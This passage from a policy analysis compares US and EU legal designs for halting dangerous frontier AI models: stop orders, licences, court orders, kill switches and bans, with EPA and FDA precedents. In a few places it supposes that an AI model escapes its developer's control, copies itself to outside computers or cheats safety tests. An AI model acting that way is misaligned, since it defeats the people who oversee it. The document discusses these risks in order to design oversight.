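Once a warning has convinced the regulator, it needs a statute that lets it issue an order a company must obey. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act sets out such a procedure for AI, from the first decision to the day the order ends. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the bill on July 23, 2026, according to the Office of Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. There was a revised version by December, according to Hashim and colleagues. The steps and deadlines below come from the July text, as formally introduced, and Congress may change some of them before it votes.

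### From the first decision to the last

Suppose testers find that a new model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. The Secretary of Commerce first makes a preliminary determination that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Normally, the Secretary must then notify the developer, hear its response and give it a chance to fix the problem. The bill sets no minimum time for this, so the Secretary could allow a week or only an afternoon. If the danger is too imminent even for that, the Secretary may skip this step but must explain why in writing and offer the developer a chance to fix the problem promptly after the order arrives.

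If the problem remains, the Secretary issues a provisional order, which takes effect as soon as the department serves it on the developer. The developer can then ask for a hearing. The Secretary must hand over all the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supports it. However, the Secretary also makes the final decision and may choose the officer who runs the hearing. The developer is therefore asking the department to correct itself, and generally cannot go to court until there is a final order.

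A final order requires the full written finding. The Secretary can issue it only while a provisional order against substantially the same activity is in force, and only after the developer has had its hearing or let the chance pass. The Secretary therefore cannot go straight to a 90-day halt, however strong the evidence.

The Secretary must rescind either kind of order once the developer meets the order's conditions, or once lifting it would no longer leave an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer can apply for rescission at any time and must get an answer within 14 days. For a developer that accepts the problem and has fixed it, applying is often better than a hearing, which can take 30 days and is mainly useful to a developer that thinks the order was wrong from the start.

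### What the order must contain

According to the U.S. House of Representatives text, every emergency order must identify the developer and the model, describe the restrictions, and set a timetable for complying with them. It must also describe "with reasonable particularity" what creates the risk and give the Secretary's reasons. The order must state what would end the order and describe any repair that would remove the danger.

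Unlike the June letter, an order under the bill would have given Anthropic a written target, such as blocking the reported jailbreak in a specified share of attempts. The Secretary can still halt a model that nobody knows how to repair, because the bill allows an order even when no repair is available.

An order may suspend or restrict all or part of a model's development, its deployment to outsiders or its use inside the company. For example, the Secretary could stop a training run but let customers keep using an earlier version, or block anonymous users but not hospitals. An order can also require safeguards, such as by letting the company offer the model only while a particular filter is running. A narrow order does less harm than a broad one if it is mistaken, and it may remove almost as much of the danger.

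Outside testers could often continue their work under an order. The bill's definition of deployment excludes access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model, so an order that suspends only deployment would not stop a laboratory from studying the model.

The Secretary cannot, however, directly order a company to take a particular action. If a company has finished training a dangerous model and keeps it on a poorly protected server, the main danger is theft. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk covers the storage of a model, but the emergency power covers only development, deployment and internal use. The Secretary could suspend all three until the company moved the model somewhere safer, but that would put no pressure on a company that had no plans to use it. Congress could fix this by adding storage to the list and letting the Secretary require specific security measures.

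### The calendar

Most of the bill's deadlines run from the day the department serves the provisional order. The table shows the longest a first round can take.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The provisional order takes effect |
| 3 | Last day for the Secretary to send the order to Congress, if the Secretary issued it on day 0 |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to request a hearing |
| 40 | Last day for the hearing decision, if the request arrived on day 10 |
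| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |
| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

The provisional order can end sooner. If the developer requests a hearing, the order lapses seven days after the decision, even if the Secretary wins. If the developer makes that request on day 0, the decision is due by day 30, so the provisional order ends by day 37. If the developer never requests a hearing, the Secretary can issue the final order as early as day 11.

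These limits affect how much a mistake costs. In the earlier example, a regulator issued ten orders, each costing $1 million a day, and five were mistaken. Those five would waste $225 million if the department corrected them all by day 45, and $675 million if it discovered the mistakes only when the final orders lapsed on day 135. The hearing is therefore worth a good deal to developers if it catches mistakes, but very little if the Secretary nearly always upholds the original decision.

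The schedule is also tight for the Secretary. A developer that waits until day 10 to request a hearing may not get a decision until day 40, which leaves the Secretary five days to issue a final order. If the decision comes after day 45, the provisional order will have lapsed, and the Secretary can't issue a final order without one in force. If the Secretary has already published methods for measuring the danger, government scientists must also complete a technical assessment within the same 45 days.

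Suppose the scientists finish on day 50, and their tests confirm that the model is dangerous. The Secretary can't issue a second provisional order against the same activity unless it rests on "materially different" facts. The rule is sensible because without it, a Secretary could issue one 45-day order after another and never make a finding. But the developer could argue that the danger is the same and only the proof is new. A court might well accept a new test result as a new fact, though it would be safer for Congress to write that into the bill.

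### Modified and derived models

The bill extends each order to any version made by altering the named model's weights. Otherwise, a company could fine-tune the model slightly in an afternoon, rename it and put it back on sale. The order also covers versions made by quantization (storing the weights less precisely so that the model runs on cheaper hardware), pruning (removing parts of the network) or merging the model with another.

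Orders also cover new models trained "in substantial part" on the halted model's outputs, weights or internal workings. This would prevent the developer from using distillation to pass the dangerous ability to a smaller model. The rule applies to "any model", so it appears to cover distilled models below the 10^26 threshold, which the rest of the bill does not cover. It applies only to models made after the order, so the Secretary would have to name any distilled copy the developer had already made.

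Such a broad rule can also halt harmless products. A company might use its strongest model to write training conversations for a small customer-service model that has no information about viruses. If those conversations were a substantial part of the small model's training data, an order against the strongest model would stop the small one too. The Secretary can exempt such models in the order, but only if the Secretary knows they exist. Requiring the developer to list its derived models within a few days and letting the Secretary quickly release the harmless ones would help.

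The order binds the developer, its affiliates and any company that takes over from them. It also binds anyone else who knows about the order and works with them on the halted activity, such as a cloud company that runs the model for the developer. It would not bind a rival that had independently trained its own model on the halted model's answers. The Secretary would need a separate order for the rival's model, and could issue one only if that model qualified as a frontier model.

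### Penalties

Anyone who violates an order faces a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation, and each further day counts as a new violation. This could ruin a small developer, but a company whose model brings in $50 million a day would still be $40 million a day better off if it ignored the order and paid the maximum penalty for one violation daily. The government might count several violations a day, one for each product or each banned use, but the bill has no rule for counting them.

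The other penalties probably matter more to a large company, partly because its executives can't pass a prison sentence on to shareholders. A person who wilfully breaks an order, or directs someone else to break it, could go to prison for up to ten years and pay a fine of up to $1 million. The Attorney General can also ask a federal court to enforce the order. The court must require compliance if the government shows that someone has violated the order or is about to. The government doesn't have to prove irreparable harm, which it usually must do to get an injunction. A company that still refused would be in contempt of court.

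### The only federal route

Under the bill, any federal official, "including the President", may restrict a frontier model because it presents an imminent catastrophic risk only by using section 8. An order issued for this purpose under another law would be unenforceable, and the developer could ask a court to say so. Without this clause, the deadlines and hearings would protect developers very little, because a Secretary who wanted to avoid them could send another export-control letter, which needs no finding and has no expiry date.

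The drafters mostly avoided the danger that an exclusive power would be too slow. The Secretary may issue a provisional order without notice or a technical assessment, and the order can take effect immediately. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary for AI Security but doesn't need that official's agreement. On June 12, the department could probably have acted about as fast under this procedure as it did under export law.

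The exclusivity clause depends on the reason an official gives. A future Secretary could cite the risk from foreign military intelligence, as the June letter did, and deny that the case involved catastrophic risk. The developer would reply that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason. A judge would then have to decide what had motivated the officials, which is difficult when they have written down very little. Congress could make the clause harder to evade by requiring any export restriction on a frontier model to include a signed statement of its grounds.

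The clause could also conflict with other legislation. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would recognise another law as authority for such an order only if that law expressly referred to section 8. If Congress passed both bills without this reference, companies could argue that the department's new power was useless against the most urgent dangers. The government would answer that one Congress can't bind the next. Congress could avoid the dispute by adding a sentence to either bill.

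Informal pressure is harder to prevent. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, notes that in August the administration reportedly completed its voluntary framework for frontier models but declined to publish it. If officials use such a framework to ask for a delay and the developer agrees, nobody is likely to sue. The exclusivity clause arguably covers such a request, because it applies to any action with the "purpose or effect" of restricting a model, but a company that wants the government's goodwill has little reason to test that in court.

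The exclusivity clause binds only federal officials. The Office of Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes a separate section that would override state laws on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic AI risks, but it does not mention emergency stop orders among them. So a state could apparently create its own power to halt a model, although a developer would surely challenge it.

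### Dangers the order would miss

A danger that builds up gradually may never seem imminent. Suppose a company updates its model every month, and each update makes a novice 5% more likely to succeed in making a toxin. The chance of success would double in about 14 months, but no single update would stand out. An official who decided against an order in March would find it awkward to issue one in April on nearly the same evidence. If the department decided in advance what level of ability was intolerable, the update that crossed that limit would justify an order even though it changed little by itself.

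Published weights are a more serious problem because an order can't bind people who have already downloaded them, unless they are working with the developer. The order can still make the developer take down its own copy and stop working on new versions, but this may reduce the danger so little that even an order that imposes little burden would be hard to justify.

The Secretary therefore has to act before publication, but the bill doesn't guarantee any time to do so. It requires a report on each new model "before or when" the developer deploys it, according to the summary from Lori Trahan's office, so a developer could lawfully publish the report and the weights at the same time. Licensed verifiers would probably see a very large developer's model earlier, but not a smaller developer's. Americans for Responsible Innovation credits the bill for including a power to halt deployment, but objects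 that it lets a company decide whether to release a high-risk model when the company has a strong incentive to do so. The power to halt deployment is a reasonable answer to this objection if the company can switch the model off, but a poor one if the weights have been published. Requiring 30 days' notice before a developer publishes a frontier model's weights would give the regulator time to use its power.

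Emergency stop orders would be harder to enforce against developers abroad. The bill covers companies operating in "foreign commerce", so a foreign firm with American customers could be a frontier developer. But an order takes effect only when the department serves it on the developer, and formal service in another country can take months. Once served, a company with no staff or property in the United States could ignore the fines. The Secretary would have more success with American companies that run the model under contract, because companies working with the developer have to obey once they know about the order. An American website that had copied freely available weights on its own initiative would probably not count as working with the developer. Congress could extend orders to such sites, but this would give the government power over companies that had no part in making the model.

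### A Secretary who answers to the President

The President can dismiss the Secretary of Commerce, and may want a model halted or left alone depending on whether its maker is a critic or a friend. The Under Secretary for AI Security would provide little protection against this, because the Secretary appoints the Under Secretary and can overrule any technical advice. Recent experience suggests that the government's experts are not especially independent either. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) reports that the tiny federal division for assessing new AI models has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

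The bill relies mainly on disclosure to discourage misuse. The Secretary must send every order to four congressional committees within three days and report to them at least twice a year on how the department has used the power. The Secretary must also publish final orders, with redactions, but need not publish provisional ones. So for up to 45 days, the public might know that a popular model had disappeared but have only the company's account of why. Publishing a short, redacted version of each provisional order would be an easy improvement.

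Disclosure is a better check on bad orders than on failures to act, because if the Secretary spares a friendly company, there is no order to send to Congress. The duty to answer referrals in writing, like the existing duty to answer National Transportation Safety Board recommendations, would leave a record in those cases too.

There is still a good argument for giving the decision to a political appointee. Halting a major product could cost billions of dollars and interrupt the work of millions of people, and voters should be able to hold someone responsible for that. As a compromise, the Secretary could make the decision, but the Under Secretary would have to attach a signed technical opinion that the Secretary could not edit. The Secretary might sometimes be right to issue an order against the experts' advice, but would have to defend it openly.

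### How the EPA suspends pesticides

American pesticide law has contained a similar power for decades. A pesticide can't be sold unless it is registered with the EPA. The agency can cancel a registration, but a contested cancellation can take years. If there is an "imminent hazard", the agency can suspend the registration in the meantime. Normally the manufacturer gets notice, has five days to request a fast hearing, and can keep selling until the hearing ends. In an emergency, the EPA can suspend the registration immediately, but the order expires after 90 days unless the agency has begun cancellation proceedings.

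The pesticide law defines imminence better than the FRONTIER Act does. Under its definition, a hazard is imminent if using the product during the time needed for cancellation would be likely to cause unreasonable harm. A slow-acting poison can therefore qualify if cancellation would take long enough for that harm to become likely.

The EPA appears to have used the emergency version only four times: against the weedkillers 2,4,5-T and silvex in 1979, the soil fumigant EDB in 1983, the weedkiller dinoseb in 1986 and the weedkiller DCPA in 2024. In the first case, a study had reported an unusual number of miscarriages near Oregon forests sprayed with 2,4,5-T, and the spring spraying season was about to begin. Other scientists soon found serious faults in the study. Dow, the main manufacturer, failed to get the order overturned and gave up defending the product in 1983.

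The emergency over DCPA, which farmers used on crops such as broccoli and onions, unfolded much more slowly. In 2013 the EPA told the manufacturer, AMVAC, to study whether DCPA affected the thyroid in young and unborn animals, but it did not receive the study until 2022. In 2023 the agency concluded that pregnant women who handled the product could be exposed to four to twenty times the level it considered safe for a fetus. It then spent more than a year looking for a way to keep some uses safe before it issued the order in August 2024. The order took effect at once, but it did little for the women who had worked with DCPA over those eleven years. The delay came mainly from the missing study, so a power to compel tests by a fixed date would have helped them more than a faster stop order.

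The suspended uses of all these chemicals ended permanently. Perhaps the EPA acted only when its case was strong, although the Oregon study suggests otherwise. Few products may also recover from an emergency halt, because customers find substitutes and the manufacturer decides that defending the product is no longer worth the money. This should worry AI developers, who often replace a model within a year. A halt of 135 days could take up much of the time a model is on the market, even if the Secretary eventually lifted it.

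The EPA issued four emergency orders in 45 years, which could mean that it was too timid. Until 1988 it had a financial reason to hold back, because the government generally had to compensate manufacturers for stock they could no longer sell. The FRONTIER Act includes no compensation, which removes that deterrent but leaves a developer to bear the whole cost of a mistaken order.

The small number also understates the power's influence, since a manufacturer that expects a suspension may withdraw the product first. AMVAC gave up the use of DCPA on lawns and sports fields months before the EPA's order. The FRONTIER Act's notice step would probably work the same way, with many developers fixing the problem before the Secretary issued an order. That would often be the best outcome for everyone. But the bill does not clearly require the Secretary to tell Congress about a notice that never led to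 an order, so a Secretary could use notices to extract unrelated concessions without leaving a public record.

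## Licences, court orders and bans as other forms of the power

Stop orders, licences and bans can all keep a dangerous product from the public, but they differ in what happens if the regulator does nothing. A product subject only to stop orders stays on the market until someone halts it. A product that needs a licence stays off the market until someone approves it, and a banned product stays off until the legislature changes the law.

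Until 1962, a company could start selling a new drug in the United States 60 days after applying to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), unless the agency objected. In September 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA doctor who handled the application, thought the safety evidence was poor. She repeatedly told the company that its application was incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time, until doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects. Thalidomide injured more than 10,000 babies, nearly all of them outside the United States. In 1962 Congress required the agency's approval before any new drug could go on sale. Kelsey had kept thalidomide off the market without that rule, but a busier or less stubborn official could have let it through by missing a deadline.

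The default matters most for products that nobody has time to examine. In the earlier example, a product brings a gain of 10 if it is safe and a loss of 100 if it is dangerous, with a 5% chance of danger. Launching it unexamined brings an average gain of 4.5. If companies develop 100 such products and the regulator can examine only 40, letting the other 60 go on sale brings an expected gain of 270, while keeping them off the market brings nothing, so the stop order is the better design. If the loss were 1,000, each unexamined launch would bring an average loss of 40.5, or 2,430 for all 60, and a licence would be better. The break-even chance of danger is the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss, which is about 9% when the loss is 100 and about 1% when it is 1,000.

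The default also affects whether companies want a well-staffed regulator. In 1992 drug companies agreed to pay fees so that the FDA could hire more reviewers, because delay cost them sales. A company that faces only stop orders has no such reason to help, and may gain if the agency is too understaffed to notice its product.

### Licences and compulsory tests

Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing system, under which developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organisations would evaluate the models, and a new regulator in the Commerce Department would oversee the evaluations. Schiff had already praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving,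 Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026).

Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. That might help developers in one respect, because a company that fails to get a licence, unlike one that gives in to informal pressure, has an official decision to challenge.

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), known as the Hawley-Blumenthal bill after a Republican and a Democratic senator, would require developers to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. They would have to hand over whatever the department requested, including code, training data and weights. Developers that refused would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. Press reports have also described the bill as an approval system. Nextgov's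 *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported that a model would have to meet safety criteria before its developer could deploy it, which is stricter than the bill's text.

But the bill sets no pass mark. A developer that had cooperated could lawfully release a model the day after it performed very badly in every test. If the department asked for nothing and tested nothing, the developer could argue that it had complied, and the model would go on sale.

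The bill is better understood as a way to collect evidence. The department would have 360 days to recommend a permanent oversight system to Congress, and the recommendation would have to address licensing. The programme would also collect data on some slow harms that most other AI bills exclude, such as damage to civil liberties and labour markets.

MIRI, a research institute that wants to prevent the premature development of superintelligence, supports the bill in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) but points out that developers would not have to disclose anything before they trained a model or used it internally. The bill defines a developer to include anyone who starts a training run, so the department could perhaps request information at that stage, but it could not delay the training.

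The proposed SAFE AI Act falls between a licence and a stop order. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on November 19, 2026 (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and a discussion draft followed. Government evaluators inside AI companies would test models before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

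A developer whose model failed the standards would be breaking the law even if the Secretary never blocked the model. This rule would have no effect unless the government had written the standards, and Hashim and colleagues report that most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months. Until then, the government would have to rely on emergency orders, which the Secretary could issue almost immediately.

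The draft also goes further than the other bills by regulating the pace of development. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation could require a company to set and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow. It could also require a minimum level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would let the Center ban fully automated AI research. A licence for each finished model cannot regulate the pace of development, because it applies only after the company has built the model.

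The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, published on December 4, would require independent testing of AI systems before anyone used or deployed them. It would also ban the most dangerous systems, whatever safeguards they had.

### The missing pass mark

A licence needs a test that applicants can pass, and nobody has a very good one for frontier models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the severe-risk evaluations and outside audits in OpenAI's proposed federal framework depend on methods that don't yet exist. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues that testers can learn a great deal about a model but can't tell when they have tested it enough to call it safe. It gives this as a reason to license private verifiers, who would have an incentive to develop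 better tests.

Drug regulators can ask for randomised trials, a method that they and drug companies both accept. Without an equivalent for AI, a licensing office would approve nothing if it insisted on proof of safety, and might approve nearly everything if it accepted whatever tests were available.

Licensing in stages would help. Drug companies try a new medicine on a few dozen people, then hundreds, then thousands, and the regulator can stop them at any stage. An AI developer could likewise offer a model to a few hundred vetted customers before opening it to everyone. Staged release works only while the developer controls the model's weights.

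### A judge who decides first

TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers and that Politico obtained in October 2026. Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine developers and their models, and would have 72 hours to tell the department about any catastrophic risk they found. To halt a model, the department would have to present its evidence to a judge of the federal district court in Washington, D.C., who would decide. No other department could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use, so an order like the June letter to Anthropic would be unlawful.

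The judge could act only against an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) reported criticism that these thresholds were high and that a company the bill would regulate had written it. TechSpot joked about the thresholds, which $999 million of damage and 49 deaths would not meet. Anthropic's spokesperson called the proposals "sensible policies" and said the company had been advocating them to federal and state lawmakers since June.

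That answer addresses any suggestion of secrecy better than it addresses the charge of self-interest. But criticism of the numbers is weak, because California, New York, Illinois and the July text of the FRONTIER Act all use the same ones, and any threshold excludes a harm just below it. A better criticism is that the list of causes, as reported, omits chemical and nuclear weapons, which California's law includes.

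The conditions are also cumulative. The harm must be large, imminent and from a listed cause, and a judge must be convinced of all three. If a dangerous model had an independent 80% chance of meeting each of these four conditions, it would have only a 41% chance of meeting them all. The FRONTIER Act has versions of the first three, so Anthropic's draft differs mainly in requiring a judge.

A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order on the day the government asks for one, if necessary without hearing the other side. The order normally lasts no more than 14 days. In March 1979 the government sued *The Progressive*, a magazine that was about to print an article on how hydrogen bombs work. Judge Robert Warren issued a temporary order the next day, about as quickly as an agency could have acted, and a longer one later that month. He reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would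 violate its rights, but wrongly letting it publish could contribute to a nuclear war. The order did not bind other people who knew the secret, and in September a newspaper printed much the same information. The government then dropped the case.

That case also suggests that a judge should decide first when the government wants to stop a developer from publishing a model's weights. Developers will probably argue that publishing weights is speech, which the Constitution strongly protects against advance restrictions. An order from a judge who has heard the evidence is more likely to survive that argument than a letter from a department. A president can also pressure a Commerce Secretary more easily than a judge.

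Anthropic's draft is weakest when a model is already doing harm, because government lawyers would have to turn a technical warning into a court filing, some of it classified, while the harm continued. The draft would be safer if it let the department issue a temporary order itself in such cases, as the Clean Air Act lets the EPA do.

### Homeland Security, the Senate talks and Brussels

The AI Kill Switch Act would give the first decision to the Secretary of Homeland Security. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the Secretary would consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, and could then order a company to slow down or shut down a system capable of catastrophic harm. Roll Call reports penalties of up to $20 million a day for disobeying. It would be unclear exactly which companies, models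 and incidents the law covered until the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the same department, wrote rules defining them.

The bill's more original part would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, or pay up to $2 million a day. A shutdown order is useless if the company can't carry it out, and Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, says no current law guarantees that it can. Congress could add this duty to any of the other designs. The duty would not help if a model had copied itself to a computer that the developer did not control.

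In the Senate, the Republican leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a separate bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarised the terms as they stood in mid-September, when the senators had published no text. Developers would have a duty to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain unsafe models, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators disagreed mainly about who would run the tests. Two days later, a coalition of advocacy groups urged Senate leaders in a letter (ARI, 2026) to let the government, "not AI companies", set binding standards.

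None of these American proposals has become law. A bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described consensus as elusive in September. Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson had warned against smothering innovation and that President Trump had called the idea of AI taking over the world a "hoax".

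The European Commission already has a power to stop a model. Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, it can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. This is formally a request, but the Commission can fine a provider that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a danger, and the Commission can demand access to the model and evaluate it. The provider normally gets at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts, unless the matter is too urgent.

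The duties on these models began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The power works like a stop order, because a provider doesn't need the Commission's approval to launch a model.

### Bans, pauses and waiting periods

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently prohibit developing or deploying superintelligent AI. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reports that a new Cabinet-level department would enforce the ban. According to MeriTalk, people who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and courts could dissolve companies that broke it.

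According to a summary of the bill quoted by MeriTalk, the ban covers any system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that a developer could easily modify to do so. A court might find that some existing models come close to meeting this definition. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill defines superintelligence more narrowly, because a system must also be able to work independently for long periods and have the potential to modify itself in ways that could escape human control. A prohibition that carries a prison sentence needs the narrower kind of definition, since developers have to know in advance what is illegal.

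The Sanders-Casar bill would also pause the development of other advanced AI until the new department was running and had written safety rules and a process for reviewing models. A president could therefore extend the pause indefinitely by leaving the department unstaffed. Congress has similarly turned a licensing requirement into an effective ban. Clinical trials that would use a human embryo with heritable genetic changes need the FDA's permission, and since 2015 Congress has repeatedly forbidden the FDA to consider applications for them.

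In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei proposed less drastic measures: compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories, and government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause but would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". The objection is that a leading company is asking for rules that its challengers can't afford to follow.

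Under a waiting period, a product stays off the market for a fixed time and then goes on sale unless somebody objects, so the regulator doesn't have to make a decision. American merger law works this way. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days. Officials can extend the wait by asking for more information, but to block the merger they generally have to persuade a judge. This gives officials time to look at a merger before the companies complete it, without letting an understaffed agency hold up every merger indefinitely.

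### The designs side by side

For US proposals with no known special rule about courts, the table assumes the ordinary rule that a company can sue once an agency's decision is final.

| Design | Who decides first | Who bears the burden | If nobody acts | Speed | When a court is involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act stop order | Commerce Secretary | Government | Model stays available | Can take effect at once | After the final order |
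| MONITOR Act | New Commerce regulator | Developer | Model stays off the market | As long as the review takes | After a refusal |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Nobody, if the developer cooperates | Developer must cooperate but need not prove safety | Model goes on sale | As long as the developer takes to comply | When the government seeks a fine |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Commerce Secretary | Developer for the standards, government for a block | Model that meets the standards goes ahead | Emergency orders early, most other measures after 18 months | After the decision |
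| AI Threat Prevention Act | Independent testers | Developer | Untested model stays out of use | As long as the tests take | After the decision |
| Anthropic's draft | Federal judge | Government | Model stays available | Hours or days if the judge can issue a temporary order | Before any halt |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security Secretary | Government | Model stays available | Fast once the rules exist | After the order |
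| Thune-Cruz-Klobuchar talks | Government | Not settled | Model apparently goes ahead | Not settled | After a block |
| Sanders-Casar ban | Congress | Nobody can apply for an exception | Superintelligence stays illegal | From enactment | When the government prosecutes |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | Commission | Model stays available | Ten working days' notice, or less if urgent | After the decision |
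| Amodei's proposal | Government | Developer for assessments, government for a block | Research use begins after 60 to 90 days | Wait starts automatically | After a block |

The proposals also differ on state law. Hashim and colleagues note that MONITOR, the SAFE AI draft and the revised FRONTIER Act all leave stronger state laws in place. Anthropic's draft and the Senate negotiators' bill would override some of them. Under the first three, a state could require a licence for a model that federal law did not regulate, and a developer that wanted to sell in every state would have to meet the strictest state's terms.

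### What licensing costs

Drugs provide the best evidence. The economist Sam Peltzman found in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) that about 40 new drugs a year reached the American market in the decade before the 1962 law, and about 16 a year afterwards. He concluded that the law had cost patients more than it saved them.

That comparison exaggerates the law's effect. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978), in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, compared the United States with Britain, which did not require the same proof that a drug worked. During the 1960s the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States, but also about threefold in Britain. Some of the missing American drugs were also no great loss. When the 1962 law made the FDA re-examine about 3,400 products it had already allowed on sale, the agency found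 that roughly 30% of them did not work.

The harm from delay is clearer. After companies began paying for extra reviewers in 1992, the FDA approved drugs much faster. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson and colleagues, 2008) estimated that earlier access saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs that later proved unsafe caused the loss of at most about 56,000. So the agency had probably been too slow, and the extra funding fixed much of the problem.

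The same calculation could give a different result for a catastrophic hazard. If a disaster killed a million people who each had 30 years left to live, 30 million years of life would be lost. If faster approval raised the chance of one such disaster by one percentage point, the expected loss would be 300,000 years of life, about equal to the highest estimate of the years gained from the FDA's reform.

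Sacks's objection has some support too. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) found that the first company to bring a new kind of medical device to the FDA waited about seven months longer for approval than those that followed with similar products, and that small firms were less likely to go first. Regulators take longer over something unfamiliar, so licensing can favour companies with the money to wait.

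Nuclear power is an extreme case of how expensive and slow licensing can be. NuScale, an American company with a design for a small reactor, says it spent more than $500 million preparing its application, which ran to about 12,000 pages. A start-up with $100 million could not have afforded that. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission finished its technical review in 2020, after about three and a half years, and took over two more years to certify the design. NuScale and its customers cancelled the first planned plant in 2023, mainly because its expected costs had risen.

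A frontier AI company already spends far more on computing than a review would cost, and a high threshold exempts most small firms. The cost would most likely hurt a challenger that has just reached the frontier. A $50 million review would take 1% of annual revenue from a developer that earns $5 billion, but all of it from one that earns $50 million. Drug law reduces this problem by waiving the FDA's fee of more than $4 million for a small company's first application. Delay would also affect AI developers more than it affects drug companies, because AI developers replace their products so often.

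### Which design suits which hazard

A licence requirement is justified despite these drawbacks when release is irreversible and a single mistake could be catastrophic. Examples include publishing the weights of a model that can help people make biological weapons and taking an engineered virus out of a secure laboratory. In either case, a stop order issued a day after release would achieve almost nothing. Where the evidence of danger is weaker, a short waiting period would be enough.

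For a model that people use over the internet, a stop order is usually better than a licence, because the developer can still switch the model off. Requiring a licence for every update would delay many harmless improvements. The regulator still needs information to know when to act, so the Hawley-Blumenthal testing duty is a useful addition. It would be more useful if it also covered internal use, because a model can escape before its developer has sold it to anyone.

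Once a model is out of control, an official who can act within hours has to make the decision, and the company needs a working shutdown switch. Whether that official works at Commerce or Homeland Security matters less than everyone knowing who it is. A judge should decide first in slower disputes, especially if the evidence is contested, the order would restrict publication, or the government has quarrelled with the company before.

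A ban makes sense when nobody has a good reason to do something, such as building a biological weapon. Superintelligence is a harder case, because its supporters expect enormous benefits and its critics think one failure could kill everyone. If the critics are right about the danger, no stop order would be quick enough, and a licence would be safe only if someone had invented a test that such a system could not cheat. Until such a test exists, a careful licensing office would refuse every application. Unlike a ban, however, licensing would let the office approve a system once there was a good enough test, without waiting for Congress to change the law.

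## Expiry, renewal and periodic review

A restriction that rests on thin evidence can become unjustified within weeks. Suppose halting a model costs $1 million a day, and leaving a dangerous model in use would cause expected harm of $10 million a day. The halt is justified if the model has more than a 10% chance of being dangerous. Officials put the chance at 20% and halt the model. It then passes a test that detects 80% of dangerous models and raises no false alarms. The chance that it is dangerous falls to about 5%, so the halt should end. But the halt will go on costing $1 million a day until someone with the power to lift it considers the result.

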